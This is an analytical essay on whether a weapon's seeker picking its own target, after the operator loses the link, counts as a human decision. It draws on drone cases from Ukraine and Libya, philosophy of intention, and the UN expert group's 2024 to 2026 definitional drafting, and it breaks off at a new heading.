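# Whether a weapon's own sensor targeting counts as a human decision when the operator cannot confirm the target

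## How a weapon finds its target after the operator loses sight of it

Terminal targeting is the last phase of an attack, in which the weapon's seeker, a sensor and its software, finds or follows the target and steers the weapon towards it. In many missiles and a growing number of drones, this happens when the operator, the person who launched or activated the weapon, can neither see what the seeker has found nor stop the attack. Heat-seeking missiles have homed in on hot objects on their own since the 1950s, as Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* notes, and cheap cameras and image recognition have since brought this ability to small drones. People who study these weapons disagree about whether the person who launches one has decided what it hits.

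Suppose a reconnaissance crew reports an army lorry on a road well behind the front. An operator sends a drone towards it and follows the flight on a screen. Before the road comes into view, jamming breaks the radio link and the screen goes blank. The drone keeps flying until its camera picks up a shape that matches the lorries in the software's training images, then dives into it. It may have hit the lorry that the crew reported, a second army lorry that came along ten minutes later, or a farmer's lorry of similar build. The operator and the software did the same thing in all three cases.

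The lorry is hypothetical, but an expert describes much the same sequence in *Without GPS and constant communication*, a September 2026 article by the Ukrainian news agency UNN. The operator guides the drone to the area, contact drops, and the drone then searches for the target and identifies it by itself. One view is that the operator had already made the decision and the seeker carried it out as a tool. The other is that the operator authorised a search and the machine chose this vehicle. Which view fits better depends a good deal on how the seeker works and why the operator lost sight of the target.

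### The stages of an attack

Soldiers divide an attack into stages, which together they often call the kill chain. Detecting an object means registering that something is there, identifying it means recognising what it is, selecting it means choosing it as the target, and engaging it means applying force. A soldier with a rifle may complete these stages in a few seconds, but with a guided weapon they take minutes or hours and are split between a person and a machine.

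Identification and selection are easy to confuse because a seeker often performs both in one step. If ten tanks stand in a field, the software may recognise all of them as tanks, but the operator or the weapon must still choose which one to hit. US policy distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by which of the two makes that choice.

*Precision Terminal Guidance for Munitions* (1997), a report by NATO's advisory group on aerospace research (AGARD), describes the phases of a weapon's flight. Before launch, planners load data about the target. During mid-course flight, the weapon travels to the target's general area, sometimes on an unguided ballistic path. The seeker then acquires the target, unless it did so before launch, and the weapon begins homing. AGARD uses "homing" to mean that an onboard seeker tracks the target and generates the steering commands.

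When the seeker switches on, it can search only a limited area, called the acquisition basket. If the report behind the attack was out of date, or the weapon drifted on the way, the seeker searches the wrong area. AGARD warns that long-range weapons can depend critically on the accuracy of the early phases. The expert in UNN's article similarly worries that an error may occur during a drone's unaided flight of 200 kilometres, and that the drone may end up threatening friendly troops or civilians.

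Engineers distinguish lock-on before launch from lock-on after launch. With lock-on before launch, the seeker acquires the target while the operator can still check it. With lock-on after launch, the seeker acquires the target in flight, when the operator may have no way to check it. These terms fit piloted drones badly, because a pilot may mark an object on the screen twenty minutes after take-off, with a clear picture and time to think. For these drones, the important distinction is whether a person could still examine what the seeker had found. Confirmation means a human check, after the seeker has found an object and before impact, that the object is the intended target or at least a lawful one.

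### Three kinds of seeker

The simplest method is a seeker that follows an object a person has already selected. Operator-controlled television guidance dates from the Second World War, according to AGARD, and automatic tracking came later. The pilot of a present-day drone flies by camera until the target is on the screen, then marks it. The software then compares each new image with the last and keeps the drone pointed at the marked patch. Many Russian and Ukrainian drones have worked this way, with the operator choosing the target and the software steering for the "last mile", according to *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* in the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita. The American Switchblade 600 is a loitering munition, an expendable armed drone that can stay over an area until it finds a target or an operator gives it one. Earlier versions could pursue a selected target after the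 data link failed, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, though operators mostly piloted them by hand up to the final dive.

The operator of such a weapon may know little at take-off, but by the handover has seen the specific object, its location and its surroundings a few seconds earlier. The software determines only where the object has gone since. This becomes harder when the object disappears, say behind a house or into smoke. The tracker can hold its course and try to find the object again, which the UNN article calls automatic target reacquisition, but it has only a pattern of pixels and a predicted position to work from. If two similar cars now stand where there was one, the pattern may not show which of them the operator marked, and the operator's judgement about one car can lead the weapon to destroy the other.

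A radar-homing seeker picks up radio emissions with a passive receiver, and its software compares them with a stored signal. The stored signal is one kind of target profile, the description a weapon compares with what it senses. Other weapons use a shape or a set of images. The American AGM-88 missile, which Ukraine uses, homes in on radar stations and air-defence systems this way, as Federico Borsari explains in an article for CEPA, a think tank on European and transatlantic affairs. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, can circle for up to nine hours and attacks only emitters within an area and a frequency range that a person set beforehand.

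At launch, the operator knows the type of radar and the area, and may know from intelligence where a particular radar was that morning. The seeker determines which emitter the weapon flies to and, in a loitering munition, when. A radar crew that notices the danger can switch off its radar, leaving no signal to follow. A missile has little flying time left and may continue towards where the signal last came from. A loitering munition can wait, but the next matching signal may come from a different radar. Military air-defence radars have fairly distinctive signals, which keeps the target profile narrow. Borsari considers the Harpy's behaviour predictable because a person fixed its rules in advance, though he acknowledges that collateral damage remains a risk. The signal does not show what is near the antenna, so a radar beside a clinic produces the same match as one in an empty field.

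Computer vision allows a seeker to recognise a class of object from its appearance. Engineers train the software on thousands of images until it can label what the camera picks up. Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă”*, a Romanian account of a New York Times investigation, gives "river", "military truck" and "person" as examples. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman told UNN that the software compares the camera image with stored examples and adjusts the engine or the control surfaces to steer the weapon towards a match. He said it does not understand the situation as an operator would.

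At launch, the person supplies the list of classes and the area. Reconnaissance may have reported one vehicle there or a whole column, but nobody needs to have seen the object that the drone will hit. The comparison between the camera image and the profile determines which object the drone hits and when. Ukraine's Hornet drones work like this on a large scale. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) reports that Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes, told the BBC that Ukraine can launch hundreds of them towards a rough area over 100 miles away. He said that software trained on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment then directs the drones onto targets as they find them.

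If the lorry a drone is following disappears under a bridge and another drives into view, the second may fit the drone's target profile just as well, and nothing in the profile keeps the drone on the first. A farmer's lorry that fits is a false match, an object that matches the profile without being a target. The operator has named a kind of target, such as "Russian supply lorries", but the drone hits one particular lorry at one place and time.

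A single drone can combine these methods. Its software may follow a marked vehicle, lose it, and then search for anything of the same class. With the link down, the operator cannot tell that the drone is no longer looking for that particular vehicle.

### Why the operator cannot check

Some drones are built without a radio link so that the enemy has no command link to jam. Whoever launches one knows beforehand that nobody will confirm the target. When a drone does have a link and it is jammed, the operator starts with a picture and a way to call off the attack, then loses both during the flight. Where armies jam as heavily as they do in Ukraine, the operator can foresee this loss but may still have expected to see the target first.

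An operator may not have time to check a target even when the link works. UNN cites long-range strikes on Russian supply traffic, where the operator can no longer fully control the process because they are too far away or would have to react within fractions of a second. Other weapons send back no picture. A missile that homes on radar emissions may have no camera, so a data link could report the missile's position without showing the operator the target. Where there is a picture, it may be too poor to judge. At dusk, in haze or over a weak connection, a lorry may appear as a dozen grey pixels, and an operator who approves an attack on that basis has confirmed very little about the target.

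What the operator could have done depends on why they could not confirm the target. A more robust radio might let them confirm it despite jamming, and a better camera might show that a patch of grey pixels is a lorry with a red cross on its side. Neither helps when the encounter lasts half a second. An operator who picked a drone without a link when one with a link was available also made a choice about confirmation before the flight. An operator whose link failed in the air did not make that choice, or at most accepted a known risk.

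Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, catalogued 24 loitering munitions from open sources and report that manufacturers advertise most existing models as having a "human in the loop". Manufacturers say the operator authorises each strike, watches through a two-way data link and can call off the strike if circumstances change. They usually describe the weapon with a working link, and without one the operator can do none of this once the drone is in flight. Bode and Watts argue that sensor-based targeting potentially makes human control over specific strikes "more nominal than meaningful". They also found that public sources reveal too little to establish how much control operators have in practice.

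### What is known about present use

The same lack of public data affects nearly everything published about current weapons. Just Security observes that contractors often describe a product in whatever terms win the contract. The intelligence services that publish findings about enemy drones belong to countries at war. Wreckage is better evidence, but it shows what a drone carried and not always how its crew had set it. The American company Anduril makes the Altius series of drones, which can recognise targets, track them and execute a whole mission without help. Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator still makes the final call on whether to attack. That is the maker's claim about how the drones are used, and it would be hard to confirm or refute by examining a crashed Altius.

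*Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a November 2026 investigation by the Ukrainian research institute Molfar Intelligence Institute and the technology news site AIN, states as fact that Russia uses drones and missiles that can navigate without satellites, lock on to targets automatically and continue homing after the link drops. It attributes to Ukrainian intelligence the claim that some Russian weapons search for and choose their own targets. It also points out that Tomahawk cruise missiles already navigated by matching the ground against stored images in the 1980s. Terrain images in a drone's memory are therefore evidence of how it navigates, but reveal little about how it selects a target.

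#### Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known early report, and one of the weakest, came from a UN panel of experts, which mentioned the Kargu-2, a small Turkish loitering munition, when it wrote about the Libyan civil war in 2021. According to Just Security, Libyan government forces used the munition against logistics convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to its operator, and some analysts concluded that it was fully autonomous. Borsari writes that the panel could not provide any evidence for the autonomous mode. The maker, STM, says the Kargu-2 uses computer vision to identify and track targets but requires an operator to engage them, and an engineer from the project privately told Borsari much the same.

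STM has an obvious interest in this answer, and one unnamed engineer's word does not settle the matter. It is also difficult, as Undark notes, to show that no human was in the loop at any point. Even without a data connection, the drone could have either searched for people by itself or followed someone an operator had marked before the connection was lost. The published evidence does not show which, if either, happened.

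#### Spiderweb

In June 2025 Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with quadcopter drones in Operation Spiderweb. How the work was divided between pilots and software is less certain than the attack itself. Just Security reports that operators selected the final target groups by hand on their screens, and that each drone carried enough software to adjust its path after losing the signal, identify and prioritise targets by camera, and detonate on impact. This describes what the drones could do, but does not show how many of them finished the attack without a link. If the description is right, the raid falls between the cases above, because a person picked the group and the software may have determined which target in it each drone hit.

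#### The V2U

Ukrainian military intelligence makes a stronger claim about the V2U, a Russian loitering munition. It says the weapon can use artificial intelligence to search for targets and choose them, as Fakty's *Розвідник з ШІ* (2025) reports. Russia has flown the V2U in combat since February 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. There is no serious doubt that the weapon exists and flies, but the claim about how it selects targets comes from one side in the war.

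Much of the public detail about the V2U drone comes from Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in military radio who examines captured drones and writes under the name Flash. Early copies had a mobile-network modem, so a person could have piloted them remotely. Telegraf's *Угроза будущего* (2026) recounts that in September 2025 Beskrestnov reported having a third captured copy without a modem and concluded that the drone no longer had any communication channel.

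The missing modem is good physical evidence that nobody could have confirmed those drones' targets in flight. Beskrestnov also wrote that V2Us had already attacked crowds at a market, but this claim rests on his statement, without published data from the drones. It is therefore unclear whether the software had "person" among its classes, misclassified market stalls as something else, or simply flew the drones to coordinates.

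#### Ukrainian drones

Ukrainian officials make comparable claims about their own side. According to Tom's Hardware, Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently the defence minister, told the New York Times that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. He added that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. His statement carries some weight because officials seldom volunteer such information about their own forces, but it is unclear from the report what was left to the operator in "autonomous mode".

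Ukraine's defence ministry counts ten times as many AI-guided strikes as at the start of the year, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says* (September 2026). In trials that the ministry ran with the state technology accelerator Brave1, each drone had to fly two kilometres, find and acquire a moving light armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it. "AI-guided" can describe both a drone that follows a lorry its pilot marked and one that finds the lorry on its own. The tenfold rise is therefore evidence that such guidance is spreading fast, but not of how often a person selected the target.

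#### Russian drones in late 2026

Russia has also begun to advertise the capability. The state news agency Sputnik reported in *俄军加大使用自行打击目标的带有人工智能无人机* (2026) that deputy defence minister Yunus-bek Yevkurov said in August 2026 that the Russian military was paying special attention to modules with elements of artificial intelligence that can find and strike targets by themselves. He had just been discussing interceptor drones, which attack other drones, so the remark is weak evidence about strikes on ground targets.

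In December 2026, Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, said that Russian forces fly AI-equipped Molniya drones against Zaporizhzhia and Geran drones against Kyiv, as UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* reports. According to OBOZ.UA's *Росія все частіше застосовує проти України ударні дрони з ШІ*, he also said that some of these drones operate fully autonomously while others mix remote and automatic control, and that the recognition software produces so many false positives that nobody should ever use it without a human.

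#### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a small mass-produced fixed-wing drone, killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. According to a New York Times investigation, operators had sent the drone towards the petrol station, and its onboard software then selected the exact aim point, most likely some propane tanks. The drone failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. On this account, an error in flight caused the deaths, so the attack does not show whether the software could tell a propane tank from something else.

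There is some evidence that software selected the target. Ukrainian air-defence officials say that the drone flew in a group of about half a dozen aircraft, none of which emitted radio traffic. In July, Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei* reported that Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to the defence minister, had described a Molniya that carried only a camera and a computer. He thought that both sides were in the early stages of testing autonomous target selection in combat. But Rzeczpospolita points out that a drone without an antenna could instead be flying a pre-programmed route.

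The recovered computer modules were not encrypted, so investigators could read the terrain images used for navigation and the code that listed which classes of object the drone should attack. Times reporters saw minicomputers inside two unexploded drones from earlier attacks, and Nvidia confirmed that the modules in the photographs were its products. Ukrainian officials and experts provided the interpretation of the code. The city's defenders evidently believe it, since they have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the image recognition.

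Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies says that, if the findings hold, this is the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Dubow (2026) writes in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* that the strike "may be" the first Russian use of a drone that relied entirely on its onboard software to target and detonate.

Other coverage, such as *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026), dropped the caution. "Fully autonomous" is a loose description of what the Times reported, because people had chosen the city, the petrol station and the classes of object, and the software chose among the objects it could recognise there. Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands the air defence of Zaporizhzhia, told the newspaper that "machines are making decisions to strike". Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at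 the aviation institute in Kharkiv, described the same system as a pre-programmed tool, trained in virtual reality to track specific objects.

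## Choosing a kind of target and choosing a particular one

An operator launches a loitering munition like the Harpy towards a range of hills that the enemy holds. Its software stores the signal of one type of air-defence radar, and the operator has marked the limits of the search on a map. Three radars of that type stand in the hills, all switched off, and the operator does not know how many there are. Two hours later, one crew switches on its radar to look at a passing aircraft, and the munition dives onto the radar. If another crew had switched on first, the munition would have destroyed that crew's radar instead, even though the operator's actions would have been the same.

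Before the launch, the operator had decided that the munition could attack radars of this type in these hills, but nobody had chosen this particular radar. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) describes this as a general feature of autonomous weapons: the operator may not know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when and where.

An operator can narrow the kind of target until perhaps only one radar could match, for example by limiting the search to one valley for twenty minutes. That makes surprises less likely, but the operator has still only described a kind of target, not chosen a particular one. If a second radar of the same type had arrived in the valley that morning, it would have matched too.

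### Intentions about a thing and about a description

Philosophers draw the same distinction for thoughts and intentions. An intention *de re* (Latin for "about the thing") concerns a particular object, while an intention *de dicto* ("about what is said") concerns whatever fits a description. In 1956 the American philosopher W. V. Quine illustrated the difference with someone who wants a sloop, a type of sailing boat. This person may want a particular sloop in the harbour, or may want any sloop.

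For the radars, the two intentions are:

- *De re*: there is a radar that the operator intends the munition to destroy.
- *De dicto*: the operator intends that the munition destroy some radar of type T.

Logicians show this difference through the order of the symbols. Let I mean "the operator intends that", T(r) "r is a radar of type T" and D(r) "the munition destroys r". An intention about a particular radar is written ∃r (T(r) ∧ I D(r)), and an intention about a kind of radar is written I ∃r (T(r) ∧ D(r)). In the hills, the second formula is true and the first is false.

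We can tell which intention someone has by asking whether another object of the same kind would have done as well. If the drone in the lorry example hit the second army lorry instead of the reported one, an operator who wanted the reported lorry, perhaps because it was carrying a certain officer, would have missed, while one who wanted to destroy army lorries on that road would have succeeded. Hitting a farmer's lorry would be a mistake for both.

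Some descriptions fit only one thing, such as "the radar that guided the missile at our aircraft this morning", even if nobody on the operator's side has seen that radar. Philosophers disagree about how much contact a person needs with an object to have a thought about it in particular, and about whether such a description is enough. A seeker can rarely use descriptions like this, because a radar's signal doesn't show what the radar did that morning. The software has to use a description like "a radar of type T within two kilometres of this point". Whether only one radar fits that description when the munition arrives depends on what has moved since the launch.

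Both sides can accept all this. They disagree about whether choosing a kind of target also counts as choosing the particular radar the munition happens to find.

### What "identify" and "select" mean

Diplomats and lawyers usually talk about "identifying" and "selecting" targets, and people use both words for choosing a kind of target and for choosing a particular one. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, tries to clear up this confusion in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Sari starts with an operator who tells a weapon to find enemy vehicles of a certain type, and a weapon that finds one. If "target selection" covers both steps, it is partly human. If it covers only the weapon's step, the weapon does all of it, but only because the definition leaves out what the operator did.

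NATO's procedure for choosing targets involves both sorts of choice, and people make all of them. The North Atlantic Council, the alliance's governing body, first approves the sets of targets that planners may consider, which is a choice of kinds. Analysts then look for objects that belong to those sets and list them as candidates. Reviewers check the intelligence on each object and whether the law allows an attack on it, and the force's commander approves a ranked list. The crew must still positively identify the object just before striking it. When a target turns up too late for all this, staff apply the same tests faster and less formally. Sari concludes that selection is a gradual narrowing-down with no single moment of choice.

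A weapon that took over the whole procedure would need nearly the computing power and intelligence of a headquarters, which Sari considers unrealistic for now. He adds that the UN panel's account of the Kargu-2 in Libya, even if accurate, does not establish that the munition did this. At the other extreme, a missile sent against one target that people have already chosen does not select a target, even if its seeker improves its aim. Most of the interesting weapons, including Sari's example, the Harpy, are in between. A person chooses a category of target, and the weapon searches an area for members of that category and attacks what it finds.

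Which of these descriptions fits a missile can depend on how the crew uses it. An anti-radiation missile fired at one known radar only refines its point of impact. Sari thinks the missile begins to resemble the Harpy if the crew widens the settings so that the seeker can select any radar of that class within a search area.

#### Five senses of "identify"

Much of the argument about these words has taken place in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which discusses lethal autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Sari found that its delegates have used "identify" in at least five senses. For a drone hunting an army lorry, to identify the lorry could mean:

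- to detect it, so that the camera registers an object that stands out from the road;
- to confirm that it is the intended target, here the very lorry that a reconnaissance crew reported;
- to match it to a target profile, which Sari considers the dominant sense now;
- to settle before the flight what the software will count as an army lorry, which engineers and planners do;
- to establish that it is a military objective, which an attacker may lawfully strike.

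A drone with computer vision can detect an object and match it to a profile. It usually cannot confirm that the object is the particular lorry the crew reported, because the profile describes army lorries in general. A manufacturer may therefore be correct in saying that a drone identifies its targets, even if the drone cannot tell one army lorry from another.

The GGE's Chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, acknowledged in a 2025 background paper that "multiple versions of identification" were in circulation. He distinguished identification before activation from identification after it, and treated recognizing one intended target as a separate case.

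"Select" has a wide and a narrow sense too. In the narrow sense, it means choosing among things that someone has already identified. Sari finds this sense in Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The article requires an attacker who can choose between several military objectives for a similar advantage to pick the one that endangers civilians least. Sari argues that even in this sense, selection is a chain of choices that begins before anyone has found an individual target.

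#### Is either function wholly automated?

Sari claims that neither identification nor selection is fully automated, even in a genuinely autonomous weapon, because people do part of the identifying when they write the target profile and part of the selecting when they choose the category of target.

This seems right about the process as a whole, and it usefully corrects the idea that machines decide everything for themselves. It settles less about the radar in the hills. People made every choice down to the type of radar and the area, and the munition's software then chose the particular radar. Sari's way of counting is also open to challenge. People print the numbers on the balls in a lottery machine, fix the rules and press the button, but it would be odd to say that they partly selected the winning number. Unlike a lottery machine, a seeker responds to what is in front of it, and the operator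 has reasons for wanting that sort of object destroyed. Still, the comparison suggests that even thorough human preparation need not amount to a human choice of the particular result.

Sari would let "select" include identification, and then ask which tasks people perform before activating the weapon and which they leave to it. He also argues that the legal duty to verify a target applies to the specific object rather than its category.

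### American, Red Cross and British definitions

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, sets US policy on these weapons. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". By contrast, the directive counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if it "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A specific target group is a discrete group of potential targets, such as one particular formation of tanks. Lock-on-after-launch missiles can count as semi-autonomous if crews use them so that the seeker's acquisition basket will probably contain only selected targets.

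The word "further" implies that a person has already intervened by activating the weapon, so a weapon can still count as autonomous even though a person launched it.

The phrase "specific target groups" leaves some choice to the weapon. If an operator selects a formation of ten tanks and the weapon picks which one to hit, the weapon may still be semi-autonomous. Ukraine's drones in Operation Spiderweb would probably qualify, if operators did pick the final target groups by hand and the software chose only which target in the group each drone hit. The American distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons therefore does not quite match the distinction between choosing a kind of target and choosing a particular one, because the operator must choose something particular, but that can be a group.

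The definition of an autonomous weapon also depends on what the weapon can do, while that of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what it is intended to do. A drone that can search for lorries by itself, but which its army means to use only against lorries that a pilot has marked, seems to fit both definitions. The classification matters because three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must do so again before the weapons enter service. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from this review only if it has no mode in which it is intended to work autonomously. A drone that loses a marked lorry and then looks for any similar one would need the review if its developers meant it to do that, but might be exempt if they regarded the behaviour as a fault. Weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden attacks are also exempt if an operator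 supervises them and they select only equipment and munitions as targets, not people.

The US government ordered a revision of the directive in June 2026. Sari's paper, which cites web pages as they stood on 19 August, still uses the definitions in the January 2023 text. It is unclear whether the department has since issued a replacement, and the 2023 text remains the policy until it does.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, has a shorter definition that omits the word "further". In its 2026 version, which Sari quotes, autonomous weapons "select and engage" one or more targets "without human intervention". Read literally, this would cover almost nothing, since somebody has to launch or activate a weapon. The ICRC presumably means intervention after that point. In 2015 it explained that selecting a target included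 searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking it. By that standard, the Harpy selects the radar it attacks.

In 2018 the British government distinguished instead between detecting a target and selecting one. It told the GGE that weapons like the Phalanx, an automatic gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship, can detect a target using parameters that their controller has specified, but cannot both detect and select a target by their own reasoning. The delegation thought engineers could automate detection without much moral difficulty, but was less sure about selection.

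On the British view, finding a particular object that fits human-set parameters seems to count as detecting it. The machine would select a target only if it went beyond those parameters and worked out for itself what to attack. The Harpy would then select its targets by the ICRC's definition but only detect them by the British one, although the ICRC and the British government would presumably agree about what the weapon does at each step. The ICRC uses "select" for settling on the particular object, whereas the British government apparently reserved it for something closer to choosing the kind of target.

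### How the GGE's wording changed

The GGE works by consensus, so it needed a definition that every participating state could tolerate. In 2019 it agreed that autonomy "in the identification, selection or engagement of a target" was one of the essential characteristics of these weapons. From 2024 it worked on a "rolling text", which in den Bosch revised between and sometimes during sessions. It called its definition a working characterization to avoid the impression that it was drafting law.

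| Date | What the weapon can do | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August 2024 | "identify, select and engage" a target, or support these tasks | First version with provisional consensus |
| 8 November 2024 | "identify and/or select, and engage" | Drops support tasks; either of the first two functions is enough |
| 12 May 2025 | "select and engage" | Drops "identify" |
| 5 September 2025 | "identify, select and engage" | Restores "identify" and defines it as scanning and matching to a profile |
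| 18 December 2025 | "identify, select, and engage" | Drops the definition of "identify"; adds the first sentence of subparagraph 1A |
| 5 June 2026 | "identify, select, and engage" | Includes a second sentence in 1A, first added in March |

The connecting words mattered as much as the verbs. With "and", a weapon has to perform every function by itself to count as autonomous, while with "or" a single function is enough. States that wanted "and" feared regulating weapons that armies already use lawfully. Those that preferred "and/or" feared loopholes, since under "and" an army might take a weapon out of the category by having someone click "approve" on whatever the machine proposes.

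Similar worries explain the dispute over the verb "identify". In den Bosch dropped it in May 2025 because he took selecting a target to include identifying it. Many delegations liked the shorter wording because it left fewer gaps. Others insisted that the two were separate phases of an attack and thought that merging them would blur the boundary with ordinary weapons. The ICRC, which had treated identification as part of selection ten years earlier, proposed restoring the verb. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, reports that delegations discussed the ICRC's new wording on the last day of the September 2025 session.

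That wording defined identification as scanning an environment and matching a person or object to a "pre-determined target profile". The December draft kept the verb "identify" but left out the definition, so delegates could still read it in whichever sense suited them. Those who welcomed the verb's return at the next session said it strengthened the principle of distinction between civilian and military targets. They were using "identify" in its legal sense, which is very different from comparing a camera image with a profile.

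### The two sentences of subparagraph 1A

A person who tells a weapon what to look for may seem to have already identified or selected the target. Subparagraph 1A addresses this.

Under the 18 December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a weapon can still be a lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS) if a human operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)". By June 2026 the provision covered any human who designs, programmes or otherwise determines a set of potential targets or their characteristics. An operator who loads a radar signal into a munition does this, as does an engineer who trains a drone's software on pictures of lorries, and both weapons are still autonomous. Without such a provision, a state could argue that no weapon identifies targets by itself because a person always wrote the profile, which would leave the category empty.

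Read on its own, however, the sentence might cover too much. A crew that has located an enemy radar might fire an anti-radiation missile at it. After launch, the seeker scans, finds a signal that matches the stored one, and steers the missile to its source without human intervention. In the plain sense of the words, the missile has identified, selected and engaged a target. The crew would reply that they had chosen the radar before firing. A strict reader could answer that they had only set the missile's parameters, and that doing so does not exclude a weapon from what the sentence covers.

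At the March 2026 session, some delegations warned that the text could cover existing fire-and-forget and homing missiles, which armies can use lawfully. The United States had argued in a September 2025 working paper that it made sense to leave such missiles out. It said that an operator generally fires a lock-on-after-launch missile expecting it to find the target the operator intends to strike. In the philosophers' terms, the American claim is that the operator has an intention about a particular thing and the seeker merely helps to fulfil it. That is plausible when the radar is where the crew thinks it is and no other matching radar is nearby.

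The drafters added a second sentence on 5 March, during that session. Its June version places a weapon outside the category when the people who plan, order or carry out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets" that the weapon will engage. The first sentence covers any human, including a programmer who has never heard of the attack, but the second covers only the people responsible for the attack. A programmer's earlier choice of object classes therefore cannot take a weapon out of the category.

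The sentences also differ in what the person determines. Characteristics describe a kind of target, while a specific target is a particular one. A specific group is harder to classify, because a group of seven tanks and the class of all tanks in an orchard may have the same members. Their members differ if an eighth tank of the same type drives into the orchard while the weapon is on its way. The eighth tank is a target if the operator chose "tanks in the orchard", but not if the operator chose the seven tanks seen in a reconnaissance picture. Most seekers could not distinguish the eighth tank from the others, so a weapon sent against the seven might well hit it.

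#### The Chair's reading in September 2026

The June wording did not make clear whether "specific" applied to "group of targets" as well as to "target", so a state might have claimed that "enemy lorries on the northern road" was a group that its officers had determined. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation at the GGE's last session said that putting "specific" before "group of targets" might make the text more precise. The paragraph remained contentious to the end. The transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that on 3 September, with a day and a half left, in den Bosch asked delegates to leave it alone while they went through the rest of the draft.

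By the following evening it had become paragraph 25 and contained the phrase "specific group of targets". Hours before the adoption, in den Bosch put on record how the Group understood that phrase. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said it meant a grouping that the personnel had determined themselves, such as "a particular formation that the personnel identified". He contrasted this with a category or class of targets within which the weapon itself determines which objects to attack. That case falls under the first sentence, so the weapon still counts as autonomous.

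This is the clearest official statement of the distinction between a kind of target and a particular one, and it comes close to the American notion of a specific target group. It answers the claim about lorries on the northern road, since a weapon that picks among them is choosing within a class. The Chair made the statement before the adoption, and the transcript is unofficial, so it is better evidence of how he wanted delegates to read the paragraph than of the paragraph's exact final wording. When he invited comments, only Turkey spoke. Its delegate did not dispute the reading but said Turkey regarded the characterization as descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings.

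In den Bosch also said that the words "is capable of" applied to the whole characterization. A weapon's design purpose and primary function do not matter, and the Group had considered but not adopted proposals to include them. The GGE's characterization differs here from Directive 3000.09, which defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one "intended" to engage only selected targets.

The emphasis on capability fits poorly with the second sentence of 1A. A weapon's capabilities depend on how engineers built it, but whether a specific target has been determined depends on what people did before a particular attack. On Monday a crew might fire a missile at a radar they have located, and on Tuesday they might fire an identical missile into a valley where they only expect to find a radar. If the paragraph is read as a whole, as in den Bosch asked, the missile is probably an autonomous weapon only on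 Tuesday. A government that wanted tight rules could still argue that the missile had the capability on both days.

In the Molniya strike on Zaporizhzhia, as the New York Times reconstructed it, whether people or software chose the target depends on what counts as the target. If it was the petrol station, people chose it, and the software only chose where to hit it. If it was one of the propane tanks there, people specified a kind of object and a location, and the software chose the particular tank. The GGE's text contains no rule for deciding whether a target is a whole site or one object within it, so both descriptions seem possible.

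### The November 2026 Review Conference

The GGE adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to in den Bosch's statement to the preparatory committee for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report contained the characterization and other elements of a possible international instrument, and the GGE recommended that the conference endorse them. Austria's delegate welcomed the common ground but complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute deletions and changes, some of them fundamental. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the agreement as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

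The Review Conference met in Geneva for five days in November and did not open treaty negotiations. Anews reports that it gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so participants settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach.

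The ICRC regretted the outcome and pointed out that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before. It wants a treaty banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricting the rest. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible.

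The wording of subparagraph 1A is therefore not law. The December 2025 draft had a clause that allowed the characterization to be changed later and certain types of weapon to be excluded, and Turkey's statement indicates that a similar clause remains in paragraph 25. Governments that want the definition to clearly exclude homing missiles, or to clearly include the Harpy, have until 2028 to argue for a change. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block the result.

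## When a launch order fixes the target

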